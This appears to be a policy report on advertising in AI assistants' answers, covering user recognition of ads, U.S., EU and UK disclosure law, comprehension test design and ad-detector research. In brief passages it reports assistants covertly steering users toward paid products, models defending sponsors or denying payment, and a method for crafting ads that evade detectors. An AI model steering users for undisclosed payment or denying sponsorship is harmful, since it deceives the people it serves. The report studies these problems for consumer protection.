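Users' opinions about commercial content in AI assistants' answers are much easier to find than tests of whether users can recognize it. In the small survey from April 2025, most respondents disliked the idea of ads in chatbot answers, but more than half expected them within a year. ChatGPT began showing ads ten months later.

Users who dislike ads won't necessarily leave. Forrester estimates that only 6% of people will switch to a paid plan, and expects heavy users to stay because they have built their habits around ChatGPT. Companies shouldn't treat this as consent, because people may put up with ads in a useful product, and some may not have noticed the ads yet.

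*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes an experiment in which 306 Americans imagined logging in to ChatGPT and choosing a plan. Some saw three plans, one of which included ads, and the others saw only a free plan and a subscription. When asked which plan, if any, included ads, all but one participant answered correctly.

People understand an ad-supported plan when a menu describes it. But the menu gives only general notice of ads, so understanding it doesn't show whether they can find the ad in an answer. Someone could correctly choose "free with ads" and later mistake a paid box for the assistant's own suggestion.

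Few surveys ask people whether they could spot an ad in an AI answer. Tang and colleagues did, and 35% of their participants thought they could, but the researchers didn't check whether they were right. Surveys about search pages suggest that they may not have been, since people in both Britain and Germany greatly overestimated their ability to spot ads there.

Users' confidence is an even worse guide to their ability to spot ads when the ad is woven into the text. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants couldn't tell whether the chatbot had mentioned a product because someone paid or because the product was common in its training data. No reader could reliably tell from the sentence alone, however much they knew about advertising. So a survey question about spotting ads means something different for labeled boxes than for woven-in ads. People who have learned to find ChatGPT's boxes may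 truthfully say they can spot ads in AI answers, and then wrongly assume that an answer without a box has no commercial content.

### What the companies measure

In March 2026, OpenAI called the early results of its ad test encouraging. It reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people seldom dismissed the ads. Both results could mean that users recognized the ads and didn't mind them, or that users didn't recognize them, since nobody loses trust over an ad they haven't noticed or bothers to dismiss it. With sponsored articles, publishers' credibility was lower only among readers who recognized the article as an ad.

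OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured trust or whether it compared people who had seen ads with people who hadn't. That comparison matters because the ads may have been very rare at the time. If Writesonic's figures are close to typical, most users in March had never seen an ad, so the ads could hardly have changed their trust.

Advertisers on ChatGPT can see how many times their ads appeared, how many clicks they got and how many sales or other actions followed. Google doesn't report results separately for ads inside AI Overviews, so advertisers can't compare clicks on ads inside the summary with clicks on ads above it. Google says people find the ads inside the summaries helpful, citing internal data from 2024, but people can find an ad helpful without realizing that it is an ad.

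Label audits, click records and users' ratings of their own ability to spot ads don't establish whether a user recognized a particular ad. Suppose a woman taps a box advertising a product under ChatGPT's answer. An audit can establish that the box was labeled "Ad", OpenAI's records can establish that she tapped it, and she might say in a survey that she is good at spotting ads. She could still have tapped the box because she thought ChatGPT had picked the product for her.

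To find out whether users recognize the box as an ad, researchers have to ask them what they think it is soon after they see it, and also ask a comparable group who saw no ad. Neither OpenAI nor Google reports such a test in its public descriptions of these ads. Either company may have run one privately, and OpenAI, which already tracks trust among its 1.2 billion weekly users, could run one at little cost.

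## What the rules require, and how other fields test comprehension

None of the main advertising rules in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires a company to test whether people recognize an ad before showing it to them. Some make an ad's legality depend on whether people understand it. Others mostly specify how a label must look and where it must go, so a company can comply with a label that its users misread.

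### The American deception test

The FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they do or decide about a product. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) applies this test to ads that look like something else. If the format misleads people about who is speaking, the ad can be deceptive even when every claim in it is true. A sentence praising the Halden's quiet night mode could therefore be illegal even though the purifier is quiet.

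The FTC considers the overall impression an ad makes, including any label. It ultimately judges the label by "whether reasonable consumers perceive the ad as advertising", not by its font or color. An ad fails if it misleads even "a significant minority" of consumers. The FTC gives no percentage, but in 1973 a federal appeals court reviewing Firestone's tire ads wrote that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an ad misled 10% or 15% of buyers.

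As a pass mark, that would require 85% to 90% of people to recognize an ad. In the sponsored-article experiments, no label led even 20% of readers to do so. But some of the readers who didn't recognize the ad had probably just forgotten the label, so a court couldn't treat all of them as misled.

The FTC would also have to show that the confusion was material. In the restaurant app that Sahni and Nair studied, a hard-to-miss ad label had no detectable effect on diners' behavior compared with an ordinary one, so the company could have argued that any confusion was harmless. But the FTC defines a material effect broadly, to include believing an ad's claims more readily or clicking on an ad one would otherwise have skipped.

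The FTC has doubted for decades that a label is always enough to keep an ad from being deceptive. In 1967 it warned that an ad might copy a news article so exactly that the caption "ADVERTISEMENT" would be "meaningless". It later challenged fake news sites that carried the word "Advertorial" in small print. It also holds that telling people the truth after they click doesn't undo the deception that got them to click. In a 1976 case, an encyclopedia company's salespeople had posed as survey-takers, and the FTC ordered the company to have them present a card stating the purpose of the visit before they entered a home. Intent disclosures like this card were first tried on chatbots about 50 years later.

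The 2015 statement also covers search engines. People expect a search engine to choose and rank results by impartial criteria, so the FTC considers it deceptive not to disclose that someone paid to have a result included or ranked higher. Someone who asks an assistant for the best purifier probably expects impartial criteria too. If so, the reasoning extends to some kinds of steering, although the FTC wrote it with lists of links in mind.

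### "Clear and conspicuous"

American rules often require a disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous". The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013) lists factors advertisers should consider, such as how close the disclosure is to the claim, how prominent it is, whether other parts of the ad distract from it and whether it needs repeating. Most of these factors concern how the label looks, but one is whether the intended audience can understand its language.

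The FTC's endorsement guides, updated in 2023, are stricter. Under their definition, quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen, a disclosure must be difficult to miss, easy for ordinary consumers to understand and, online, "unavoidable". A disclosure that people can avoid by not clicking a link doesn't qualify. The window that named the advertised products in Tang and colleagues' chatbot would fail because users had to click a "Sponsored" link to open it. The link itself was visible without a click, but so few users reported noticing it that it may have been too easy to miss.

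### What the FTC has said about AI answers

In a May 2023 blog post, FTC staff wrote that generative AI output should clearly separate paid from unpaid content, as search results should. They added that people should know if a response is steering them to a particular product "because of a commercial relationship". The guidance covers steering as well as visible ads, but a staff post isn't a binding rule.

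The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until July 31, could matter more. Under the proposal's theory, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a company may deceive users if it designs its AI system to pursue undisclosed objectives that differ from what they reasonably expect. A disclosure could solve the problem only if it were prominent enough to change those expectations, and one buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

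Inside Privacy's examples involve ideology, political pressure and state laws, not advertising, but a secret instruction to favor the Halden fits the theory at least as well. It would be odd for the FTC to treat an undisclosed political slant as deception and an undisclosed payment as something less serious.

### "This is AI" and "this is paid for"

Many new laws on chatbots require a notice that the user is talking to a machine. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the laws of several American states. Maine requires businesses to disclose a bot if consumers might take it for a human. Utah requires sellers who use generative AI to say so when a consumer asks. The FTC's general standard requires disclosure of a chatbot only when its presence is unexpected and material.

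By that standard, a notice about payment is usually more useful than a notice about AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment showed that people usually know without being told that they are talking to a chatbot.

Under the Utah Code (2025), a mental health chatbot may not advertise a specific product unless it clearly identifies the ad as an ad and discloses any sponsorship or business affiliation. A separate section, the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), requires the chatbot to disclose that it isn't human. A chatbot that advertised a meditation app after disclosing only that it was AI would break the law.

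The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make chatbots state at the start of each conversation, and regularly afterwards, that they aren't human. It also contains an unusual duty to "take reasonable steps to ensure users understand" a chatbot's nature and limitations. This duty concerns what users understand, but the bill gives no way of measuring that. Another Senate bill, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), would ban advertising targeted at children in certain AI systems. Disclosures did little to help children in the studies that Eisend and colleagues pooled, so a ban is easier to defend for children than another label.

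### A bill on paid content in AI answers

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in late August, deals directly with commercial content. It would apply to AI chatbots and AI search summaries with more than 50,000 monthly users. PolicySoup's page on the bill (2026) lists it as H.R. 10146, referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

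Operators would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement leads an answer to mention a product or influences a ranking or omission. This would cover steering, which most rules were not written for. The notice would have to be in plain language, visible without scrolling, and shown with or before the content. It would also have to stay attached when someone saves, exports or shares the conversation. That would help with ads in text that people use elsewhere, though it isn't clear whether pasting just a cover letter into an email counts as sharing the conversation.

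The bill is much less specific about what users must learn from the notice. The notice must identify the nature of the relationship, such as "paid promotion", but not who paid or which part of the answer changed. A line above the purifier comparison reading "This answer includes a paid promotion" would apparently comply. The shopper still wouldn't know that Halden's maker had also paid for the unenthusiastic description of the Brisa.

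Operators would also have to let users ask whether any answer they received was subject to a commercial arrangement, and could not instruct a model to deny one. The ban doesn't cover denials that a model produces without such an instruction. One of Tang and colleagues' participants may have received a denial of this kind when the model answered that it wasn't being paid. Another clause, which forbids presenting sponsored content as the product of the AI's own "organic" reasoning, might cover such a case.

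Qiu and Mei point out that paid advertising is only one source of commercial influence, and that each source needs its own remedy. They suggest disclosure for paid ads, antitrust enforcement when a company favors its own products, and better security when outsiders manipulate the assistant. The bill includes only the first remedy. It would seem to require no notice when an assistant promotes a purifier made by its own operator, though a shopper would surely want one.

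People harmed by a violation could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner (2026) lists two consumer groups as supporters. Any of these bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### The European Union

The EU's main rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A trader breaks it by hiding a message's commercial intent if that intent isn't apparent from the context and hiding it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. This resembles the American test, but the directive's preamble states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", so national courts can rely on their own judgment of how a typical person would react. They can consider surveys, but no particular percentage of confused users decides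 a case.

The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect. These include paid editorial content that isn't clearly identified as paid and, since 2022, search results that don't clearly disclose ads or payments for a higher ranking. If an assistant's product recommendations count as search results, a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a missing disclosure changed anyone's choice.

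The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires platforms to give users more information. Each user must be able to identify an ad as an ad in real time, and see on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main reasons they are seeing it. A user who knew all this would come close to understanding the ad, but the requirement doesn't cover how payment changed the surrounding content. The duty applies to "online platforms", which store information for users and spread it to the public. An assistant writing a private answer for one person doesn't obviously fit that definition.

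Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, but its basic requirement for chatbots is only that people be told they are interacting with AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require the sponsor's name and, for targeted ads, the logic of the targeting. They would make operators' disclosures of intent binding and auditable, because operators could otherwise misreport their aims.

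On November 11, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would repeal the 2005 directive, turn its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers* reports that the Act would require more disclosure from influencers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists how well the Act would protect people who use AI agents among the questions that still need careful thought. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

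### Britain

The British advertising industry's code requires ads to be "obviously identifiable" as ads. The Advertising Standards Authority applies the code case by case and can have ads changed or withdrawn, but it doesn't set the share of people who must recognize an ad as one.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 backs this with legal force. Its consumer rules, which took effect in April 2025, keep much of the European approach, including the average consumer test and the ban on paid editorial content that isn't identified as paid. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court.

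| Rule | Status | Which fact must people learn? | What makes a notice good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception standard | In force | Any fact whose absence would mislead them | Its effect on reasonable consumers |
| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | House bill | "This is paid for" | Mostly its look, timing and position |
| EU unfair practices directive | In force; the Commission proposes to replace it | "This is paid for" | Its effect on the average consumer, or clear disclosure for listed practices |
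| EU Digital Services Act | In force for online platforms | "This is paid for", by whom and why | Whether users can identify the ad, with prominent marking |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applicable since August 2026 | "This is AI" | Whether it informs people clearly |
| UK consumer law and advertising code | In force | "This is paid for" | Its effect on the average consumer, and whether the ad is obvious |

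### Fields that set a pass mark

Several of these rules depend on what people understand, but none specifies what share of people must understand. Safety engineers and medicines regulators have had to choose such thresholds, or at least methods for setting them, because misreading a symbol or dose can kill someone.

| What is tested | Task | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety symbols (American standard) | Explain what the symbol means | At least 50 people | 85% correct, and no more than 5% dangerously wrong |
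| Medicine leaflets (EU) | Find a piece of information and explain it | Two rounds of 10 people, after a small pilot | 90% find it, and 90% of those understand it |
| Non-prescription drug labels (US) | Apply the label to invented cases | No fixed number, but must include people with limited literacy | Set in advance for each important message |

The American standard for safety symbols, ANSI Z535.3, uses open questions so that participants can't guess the right answer from a list. The pass mark usually cited for the international equivalent is lower, at 67%. The American standard also counts "critical confusions", answers that are the opposite of the intended meaning or would lead to dangerous behavior. In a well-known example, drug makers used a symbol of a pregnant woman with a line through her to warn that a medicine causes birth defects, and some women thought it meant the pills were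 contraceptives.

Counting these answers separately makes sense for advertising too, because a user who doesn't know what "Sponsored" means is uninformed, but one who thinks it marks the assistant's own top choice is worse off than with no label.

For medicine leaflets, the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes interviews in which participants answer about a dozen questions with the leaflet in front of them. It sets a target of 90% of participants finding the information and 90% of those understanding it, which is 81% overall, or 16 out of 20 participants. Each question has to meet this target separately, so good results on easy questions can't make up for confusion about overdoses.

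Twenty people is a small sample. If only 70% of patients could answer a question, the leaflet would still pass on that question about 24% of the time. The method works better for finding faults and fixing them between rounds than for certifying a precise level of understanding.

The Food and Drug Administration's 2010 guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, has the manufacturer decide in advance which messages matter most and what share of people must understand each one, with a higher target where a mistake would do more harm. There is no universal threshold. Participants have to apply a warning, not just recite it. For example, they might read about a man with a stomach ulcer and say whether he should take the drug.

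The agency also distinguishes understanding from behavior. For some drugs, it expects further studies in which people decide whether the product is right for them or use it at home. It repeatedly refused to allow nonprescription sales of the cholesterol drug lovastatin, partly because too many people in such studies chose it when the label indicated they shouldn't.

These pass marks don't transfer directly to the advertising experiments. Patients can look at the leaflet while they answer, whereas Amazeen and Wojdynski's readers had to remember a page they had left. Patients also know to look for warnings, but a shopper reading an AI answer has to notice the label unprompted, which makes 85% a much harder target.

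### Making companies prove that customers understand

Law professor Lauren Willis argued in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015) that regulators should judge companies by what their customers understand. The regulator would choose the facts that matter, independent testers would question a random sample of the company's customers, and the company would have to show that enough of them knew those facts. The company could decide how to achieve this, for example by rewriting the label, changing its advertising or selling a simpler product.

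She reasons that a regulator can design a good form and test it in a quiet room, but the company decides what customers see and hear around it. American banks, for example, need a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on most debit card purchases. In earlier work, Willis described how banks gave the required notice but marketed the service so hard that many of the customers likely to pay the most fees signed up. A company that constantly tests its designs to increase sales will tend to find whatever weakens a required notice, even if nobody there sets out to mislead.

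Willis's argument suits AI assistants well. The wording and position of ChatGPT's ad label changed within a few months of launch, and new formats followed. A rule about wording or placement would need updating each time, while a rule that most users must recognize the ads would still apply, and OpenAI would have to find out whether a new design made them harder to recognize. Under the FTC's 2015 statement, labels are already judged by whether people recognize the ads, but the FTC has to discover a problem and then bring a case. Under Willis's approach, the company would have to produce evidence that users recognize its ads.

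Cost, the most obvious objection to a testing duty, is a weak one for the largest companies. A survey of a few thousand people is a trivial expense for a service with more than a billion users. It would be a real burden for a small service, so the House bill's threshold of 50,000 monthly users would be far too low for such a duty.

Preventing companies from gaming the test is a harder problem. A company could coach users on the test question without teaching them anything else, or show clearer labels while the testers were at work. Both would be more difficult if independent testers varied the questions and sampled ordinary customers without warning. Unless the test penalized false alarms, a company could also pass by making users so suspicious that they called everything an ad. Worst of all, if the test covered only visible ads, a company could pass by replacing its ad boxes with answers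 that steer users.

Critics can also argue that the approach would discourage innovation, since people are bad at recognizing any new ad format at first. A short grace period would help. A performance standard also restricts designers less than a detailed labeling rule, which forbids better ideas along with worse ones. There seems to be little reason for the law to protect a format that users never learn to recognize.

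Any threshold is partly arbitrary. No disclosure will be understood by everyone, and the 85% for symbols and 81% for leaflets reflect judgments about physical danger rather than the harm of overpaying for a purifier. The threshold might vary with the possible harm, as it does for American drug labels, and be lower for a cheap product than for a loan. Average comprehension can also be high even if one group understands much less. The FTC already considers how an ad affects the people it targets, which would matter if poorer users see more ads, as the audit of ChatGPT suggests.

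For some products, no practical amount of explanation will get enough customers to pass a comprehension test. Willis therefore proposes a second type of standard, suitability, based on whether customers end up using the product in a way that fits their circumstances. Suitability may be the better standard for steering, because an auditor can check whether the assistant sends people in financial trouble to a payday lender, even though users can't compare a steered answer with one they never saw.

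British financial regulation has adopted part of this idea. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to help retail customers understand their products and, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them. The duty sets no pass mark, and firms can do the testing themselves. Still, it shows that a regulator can make companies responsible for whether customers understand a disclosure, as well as for providing one.

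## How to test whether users understand

This section proposes a test that a regulator could use if it required AI companies to prove that users recognize their ads. None of the experiments described so far is adequate as it stands, but each has a flaw that another avoids, so the test combines their better parts. Most of its steps come from published experiments or from guides to surveys used in court. The combination, the question wordings, the suggested pass marks and the purifier figures are new and untested.

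### Setting up the test

Participants should use their usual assistant, on their own device, for something they want to do anyway. Readers of the sponsored banking article had nothing at stake, and most book buyers in the steering experiment would have preferred a dollar to the book. Researchers could instead recruit people who are about to buy an air purifier, give them $100 toward it, and ask them to choose one with their assistant's help.

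The invitation should describe a study of shopping, because people who expect questions about advertising will look for it. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025) lists, among the things to examine, what respondents knew about a survey's purpose and sponsor. The guide is a chapter of the manual that American judges use to evaluate scientific evidence.

A test needs more than one shopping question and more than one assistant. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 2,528 real requests for commercial advice, which would make good test tasks. They also examined 1,536 answers to product questions. Among the answers that recommended products, ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. People may well treat "I'd buy the Halden" as they would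 a friend's advice, so a label that works in Gemini could fail in ChatGPT.

The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request, so the software has to save the exact answer each participant saw. The test also has to run in the consumer app, because answers from the developer API weren't a valid substitute for what consumers see.

The software then randomly assigns each participant to an ad-free version, the current label or an improved label. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable. In the article experiments, by contrast, readers who recognized the ad may have differed in other ways from readers who missed it. A company can generate one answer and display it in all three versions. Outside researchers can change the label in the participant's browser, as Edelman and Gilchrist did with search ads. In either case, the model should get no information about the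 label, or it may defend the sponsor, as some models did in the bookshop.

The ad-free version, which serves as the control, is the hardest to get right. *Under Armour defeats Lanham Act claim, must continue to fight tortious interference* (2026) describes a survey about whether Under Armour's web pages implied a government finding on a product. After questioning from Under Armour's side, the expert redid the survey so that the test and control pages had matching images, font sizes and text lengths. Otherwise, people might have been reacting to differences in layout.

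By the same logic, the ad-free purifier answer should include the same Halden card at the same size, but unpaid and unlabeled. If the ad is woven into the text instead, the ad-free answer should include an equally specific sentence that nobody paid for. Tang and colleagues' experiment lacked such a control.

Unlike a label on an ad card, a general notice such as "answers may contain ads" remains when there is no ad. Testing an improved version that includes such a notice therefore requires a separate ad-free group that also sees the notice, so that researchers can count the false alarms it causes.

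### The questions, in order

*False or Deceptive Advertising Surveys*, by the litigation consulting firm IMS, describes the usual question order as "funnel and filter". Respondents first answer a question about the overall message, then a filtered set of them answers narrower questions.

Tests of AI assistants' answers should move from general questions to specific ones, and every participant should get every question. The 2017 article experiment used a filter question to decide who got the later ones, which may have excluded some readers who knew that a bank had paid.

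| Step | What participants do or answer | Flaw it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Pick a purifier, which they will receive | People predict their own purchases badly |
| Open question | "What did the assistant show you, and why do you think it showed you that?" | A question about ads plants the idea of ads |
| Pointing | "Tap anything that was there because a company paid, or tap 'Nothing'" | "Yes, I saw an ad" may refer to something else on the page |
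| Who paid | "Which of these companies, if any, paid?" | People can spot an ad and misidentify who is behind it |
| Effect on the answer | "Did a payment change what the assistant wrote about the purifiers?" | People can recognize a paid card and misjudge the advice around it |
| Second choice | Learn exactly what was paid for, then keep the purifier or swap it | The first purchase doesn't show what the buyer knew |

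The open question should come within a minute of the choice, with the answer off the screen, to measure what people took in while shopping. A longer delay would also test memory, as it did in the 2017 experiment. The answer should then reappear for the pointing question, which measures what people can find when they look. Some people will notice the label only at that stage, so researchers should report the two results separately.

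Pointing also avoids the word "bias", which made the detection score in the bookshop experiment hard to interpret. Participants must be able to tap any sentence, because the paid part of a steered answer may be a lukewarm sentence about the Brisa.

A survey should ask separately who paid and whether the payment changed the answer. Mondaq's *Using survey results to substantiate advertising claims* describes a case in which the National Advertising Division, the American ad industry's self-regulator, rejected a survey question that combined saving more money with spending less. "Did Halden's maker pay to influence the answer?" has the same fault, because a person can correctly identify who paid but be wrong about whether the payment influenced the answer.

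Both questions need a "don't know" option, and the order of the other options should vary between participants. The 2011 edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* lists guessing, leading follow-up questions and order effects as problems judges should check for.

Every question should be about the specific answer shown. According to National Law Review, surveys in deceptive-advertising disputes should ask what an ad communicates about the product, because people already have their own beliefs. Someone who thinks every technology company takes bribes will say that Halden's maker paid, and will sometimes be right by chance. The ad-free group shows how often that happens.

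The correct answers depend on whether the maker bought only a box or the comparison as well.

The second choice, adapted from the repeated dollar offer in the bookshop, shows whether what users didn't know mattered to them. If many more people swap in the current-label group than in the improved-label group, the current label left out something they cared about. The ad-free group should get an equally long explanation and the same offer, because some people will swap whenever they are asked. For a steered answer, the explanation should include the comparison the assistant would have written without the payment.

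The swap is also the step closest to a legal standard. IMS's *Conducting materiality surveys for false advertising litigation* traces that standard to a 1974 federal court decision, which required a deception to be "likely to influence the purchasing decision". A survey could ask people whether they would have chosen differently, but Diamond and colleagues warn that such predictions can be wrong even when people answer sincerely. Their example is a survey before the September 11, 2001, attacks asking people whether they would volunteer for military service if somebody bombed Washington.

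### Counting false alarms

Suppose 200 people see the paid Halden card and 200 see the same card unpaid. In the first group, 60% tap something as paid. In the second, 25% do, some because they are guessing and some because they assume that any product picture must be an ad. (The control group in which 29.5% remembered an absent label suggests that 25% isn't far-fetched.)

Net recognition is 60 − 25 = 35 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

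35 ± 1.96 × √(60 × 40/200 + 25 × 75/200) = 35 ± 9,

or about 26 to 44 points.

Net recognition has a weakness, because it can change when people merely become readier to say "ad". Psychologists who study detection use a sensitivity index called d′ ("d prime") to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say yes:

d′ = z(share who report an ad when there is one) − z(share who report an ad when there is none)

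The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the example, d′ = 0.253 − (−0.674), or about 0.93. A d′ of zero means that people can't tell paid cards from unpaid ones.

The idea is that every answer feels more or less like an ad to its reader, who reports an ad once that feeling passes some threshold. A good label makes ads easier to tell apart from other answers. A vague warning just lowers the threshold, so readers report more of the ads but also mistake more honest recommendations for ads.

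| Version | Report an ad when there is one | Report an ad when there is none | Net recognition | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current label | 60% | 25% | 35 points | 0.93 |
| Current label and a vague warning | 82% | 50% | 32 points | 0.92 |
| Current label and an alarming warning | 95% | 76% | 19 points | 0.94 |
| Clearer label | 80% | 25% | 55 points | 1.52 |

After the alarming warning, people are no better at telling ads from advice, and three-quarters of them now distrust an unpaid recommendation. A company could still present the warning as a success by reporting only the first column.

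The index has its own assumptions. Another common correction, used in multiple-choice exams, assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. It puts the share who know at (60 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 47%, for the current label and (82 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 64%, for the vague warning, which would mean the warning helped a good deal.

The pointing question can help show whether the warning helped people recognize the ad or only made them more suspicious. If it helped, the additional people who report an ad should tap the Halden card rather than places all over the page. But the card is also the obvious place to guess, so researchers should compare these taps with those in the ad-free group.

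With 200 people in each group, d′ is also rather imprecise, with an interval from about 0.67 to 1.19. Researchers should report the raw shares too, so readers can apply whichever correction they prefer.

### Who takes the test, and how often

An average result can hide a group of users who understand very little. Younger people did better than older people with sponsored articles but worse with search ads, so the sample needs enough people of every age to report results for each age group. It also needs both new and daily users, and people reading in each language the product supports. Each translated label needs its own test, because the nearest equivalent in another language might suggest a charity more than an ad.

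Reporting results separately for each user group requires many more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 70% in the share of users who understand, a test needs about 360 people for each version of the label. Testing three versions in four user groups would take about 4,300 people. A company with a billion users can run a test that large, but an academic team would struggle to.

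One session can't show whether people learn to spot the ads or learn to ignore the labels. Researchers could follow users for eight weeks and ask each person only once, in a randomly chosen week, because questions about ads teach people to look for them. The people asked in week eight would then have eight weeks of ordinary experience and no practice with the test. Comparing their answers with those from week one would test the persuasion knowledge model's prediction that recognition improves with exposure.

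Results for phones should be reported separately, because a label may sit just off the bottom of the screen. The software should record whether the label was ever in view. If it wasn't, the label has to be moved, because rewording it won't help.

Voice assistants give users nothing to tap, so researchers need another way to ask which part of an answer is paid. They could replay the answer and ask people to press a button when a paid part starts and again when it ends. Someone who marks the start correctly but marks the end three recommendations too late has noticed the cue and misunderstood how much of the answer it covers.

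The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the label, the ad format or the model. A new model matters even if the screen looks the same, because it may write smoother ads or give more personal-sounding advice. An annual test would be too infrequent, given how quickly ChatGPT's ad label changed. A small continuous test would avoid arguments about which changes are big enough to require a new test. With 200 people a week seeing the current label, a company could measure raw recognition to within about 2 percentage points every three months.

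### What ad detectors can do

Software can also look for ads, and it is much cheaper than people. Researchers usually score a detector by its precision, the share of flagged answers that contain an ad, and its recall, the share of ads it flags. The F1 score combines the two and runs from 0 to 1.

Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, collected 11,303 answers from the AI search engines Microsoft Copilot and YouChat. They had GPT-4 write ads into copies of the answers, producing 6,041 examples with ads. Two small language models trained on this data found the ads easily, and the better one reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 on a test set covering all ten topics.

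But the detectors had partly learned to recognize GPT-4's phrasing. When an ad had no natural connection to the answer, GPT-4 tended to introduce it with a stock phrase such as "for those who", which appeared 399 times. A detector that relies on such phrases will miss ads that start differently.

Later researchers tested detectors on unfamiliar ads.

| Detector | On familiar ads | On unfamiliar ads |
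|---|---|---|
| MiniLM trained on the 2024 data | F1 about 0.95 (Schmidt and colleagues) | F1 0.58 on the 2025 data (Kiesel and colleagues) |
| DeBERTa trained on the 2024 data | About 98% accuracy (Kim and colleagues) | 33% to 35% of ads caught |
| MiniLM trained on the 2025 data | F1 0.957 (Heineking and colleagues) | F1 0.760 |
| Random forest, a simpler method | F1 0.898 (Heineking and colleagues) | F1 0.554 |
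| ModernBERT, judging word by word | F1 0.997 (Heineking and colleagues) | F1 0.992 |

The second result in the first row comes from a competition run by Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025, *Overview of Touché 2025*). It used 6,748 new answers, 2,055 of them with ads. The best entry reached an F1 score of 0.77 and the runner-up 0.64. The runner-up was almost always right when it flagged an answer but missed more than half of the ads.

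The organizers also looked at why their detector failed. It missed ads for things the user had asked about, such as a PlayStation 4 console in an answer about playing PS4 games online, and ads whose selling points were scattered through the answer. It wrongly flagged text as advertising because of bold type, gushing vocabulary and the word "consider".

Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *TeamCMU at Touché*, showed how an advertiser could use an ad detector to choose ads that evade it. They improved their detector with harder training examples until it caught about 90% of the ads in new styles. Then they had a language model write ten versions of each ad and used the version the detector rated least likely to be an ad. The detector caught only about half of the ads chosen this way.

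The most encouraging result comes from Heineking and colleagues, who used 44,727 answers, 13,996 of them with ads. They kept the products and the surrounding answers the same, but had newer models write the ads in four styles, from openly emotional to covertly rational. The covert, rational ads caused MiniLM's drop in the table. ModernBERT still detected nearly all the ads, missing 22 of 1,904 in its worst case, compared with 3 of the familiar ones. A label that highlights the paid words must also mark exactly where an ad begins and ends, and ModernBERT was much less accurate at this, with an F1 score of 0.69 on the covert, rational ads.

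In these experiments, a model added the ad to a finished answer, so even the best detector's results don't cover answers that an assistant writes from the start to promote a sponsor.

Ads were also common in the test data, appearing in about 31% of answers. The MiniLM detector wrongly flagged only about 1% of the ad-free answers. But if 3% of answers in everyday use contained a woven-in ad, about a quarter of the detector's warnings would be false.

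Detectors could still help with a human test by searching live products for unlabeled promotion or checking that an ad-free control answer doesn't read like an ad. They may also become part of ad blockers. In Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, competitors are asked to detect ads, locate them, and rewrite the answers without them.

### Why a detector can't stand in for a user

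Software is better than people at spotting some ads and worse at spotting others. Schmidt and colleagues gave three annotators 50 ads that GPT-4, used as a detector, had missed, and the annotators overlooked only 3. The annotators also looked at 50 answers that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged as containing an ad, and most of them saw an ad in 26 of those answers too. None of the 50 answers contained inserted advertising, but some already had the tone of a company's website.

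People may easily spot an ad that software misses, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who only wants to know about filters may overlook an ad that software catches every time. Even a perfect detector would show only that an ad is present, not whether a shopper thinks the maker paid for the card, the ranking or the whole comparison. Language models that judge answers are no better a substitute for readers, since the two often disagreed about ad placement.

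### Audits of logs and instructions

An auditor with access to a company's systems can find out things that users and detectors can't. Payment records show who paid, display logs show which label appeared and where, and the instructions given to the model show whether the company told it to favor the Halden.

A test with human participants needs these records as an answer key. Without them, researchers would have to mark answers against the company's public promises. If a company promised independent comparisons but secretly sold them, researchers would mark suspicious users wrong and trusting users right.

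Outsiders can't easily reconstruct the records from the answers. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports brand preferences that persist across models, topics, repeated questions and types of user. An assistant that keeps recommending the Halden may do so only because its training data included a lot of text about it.

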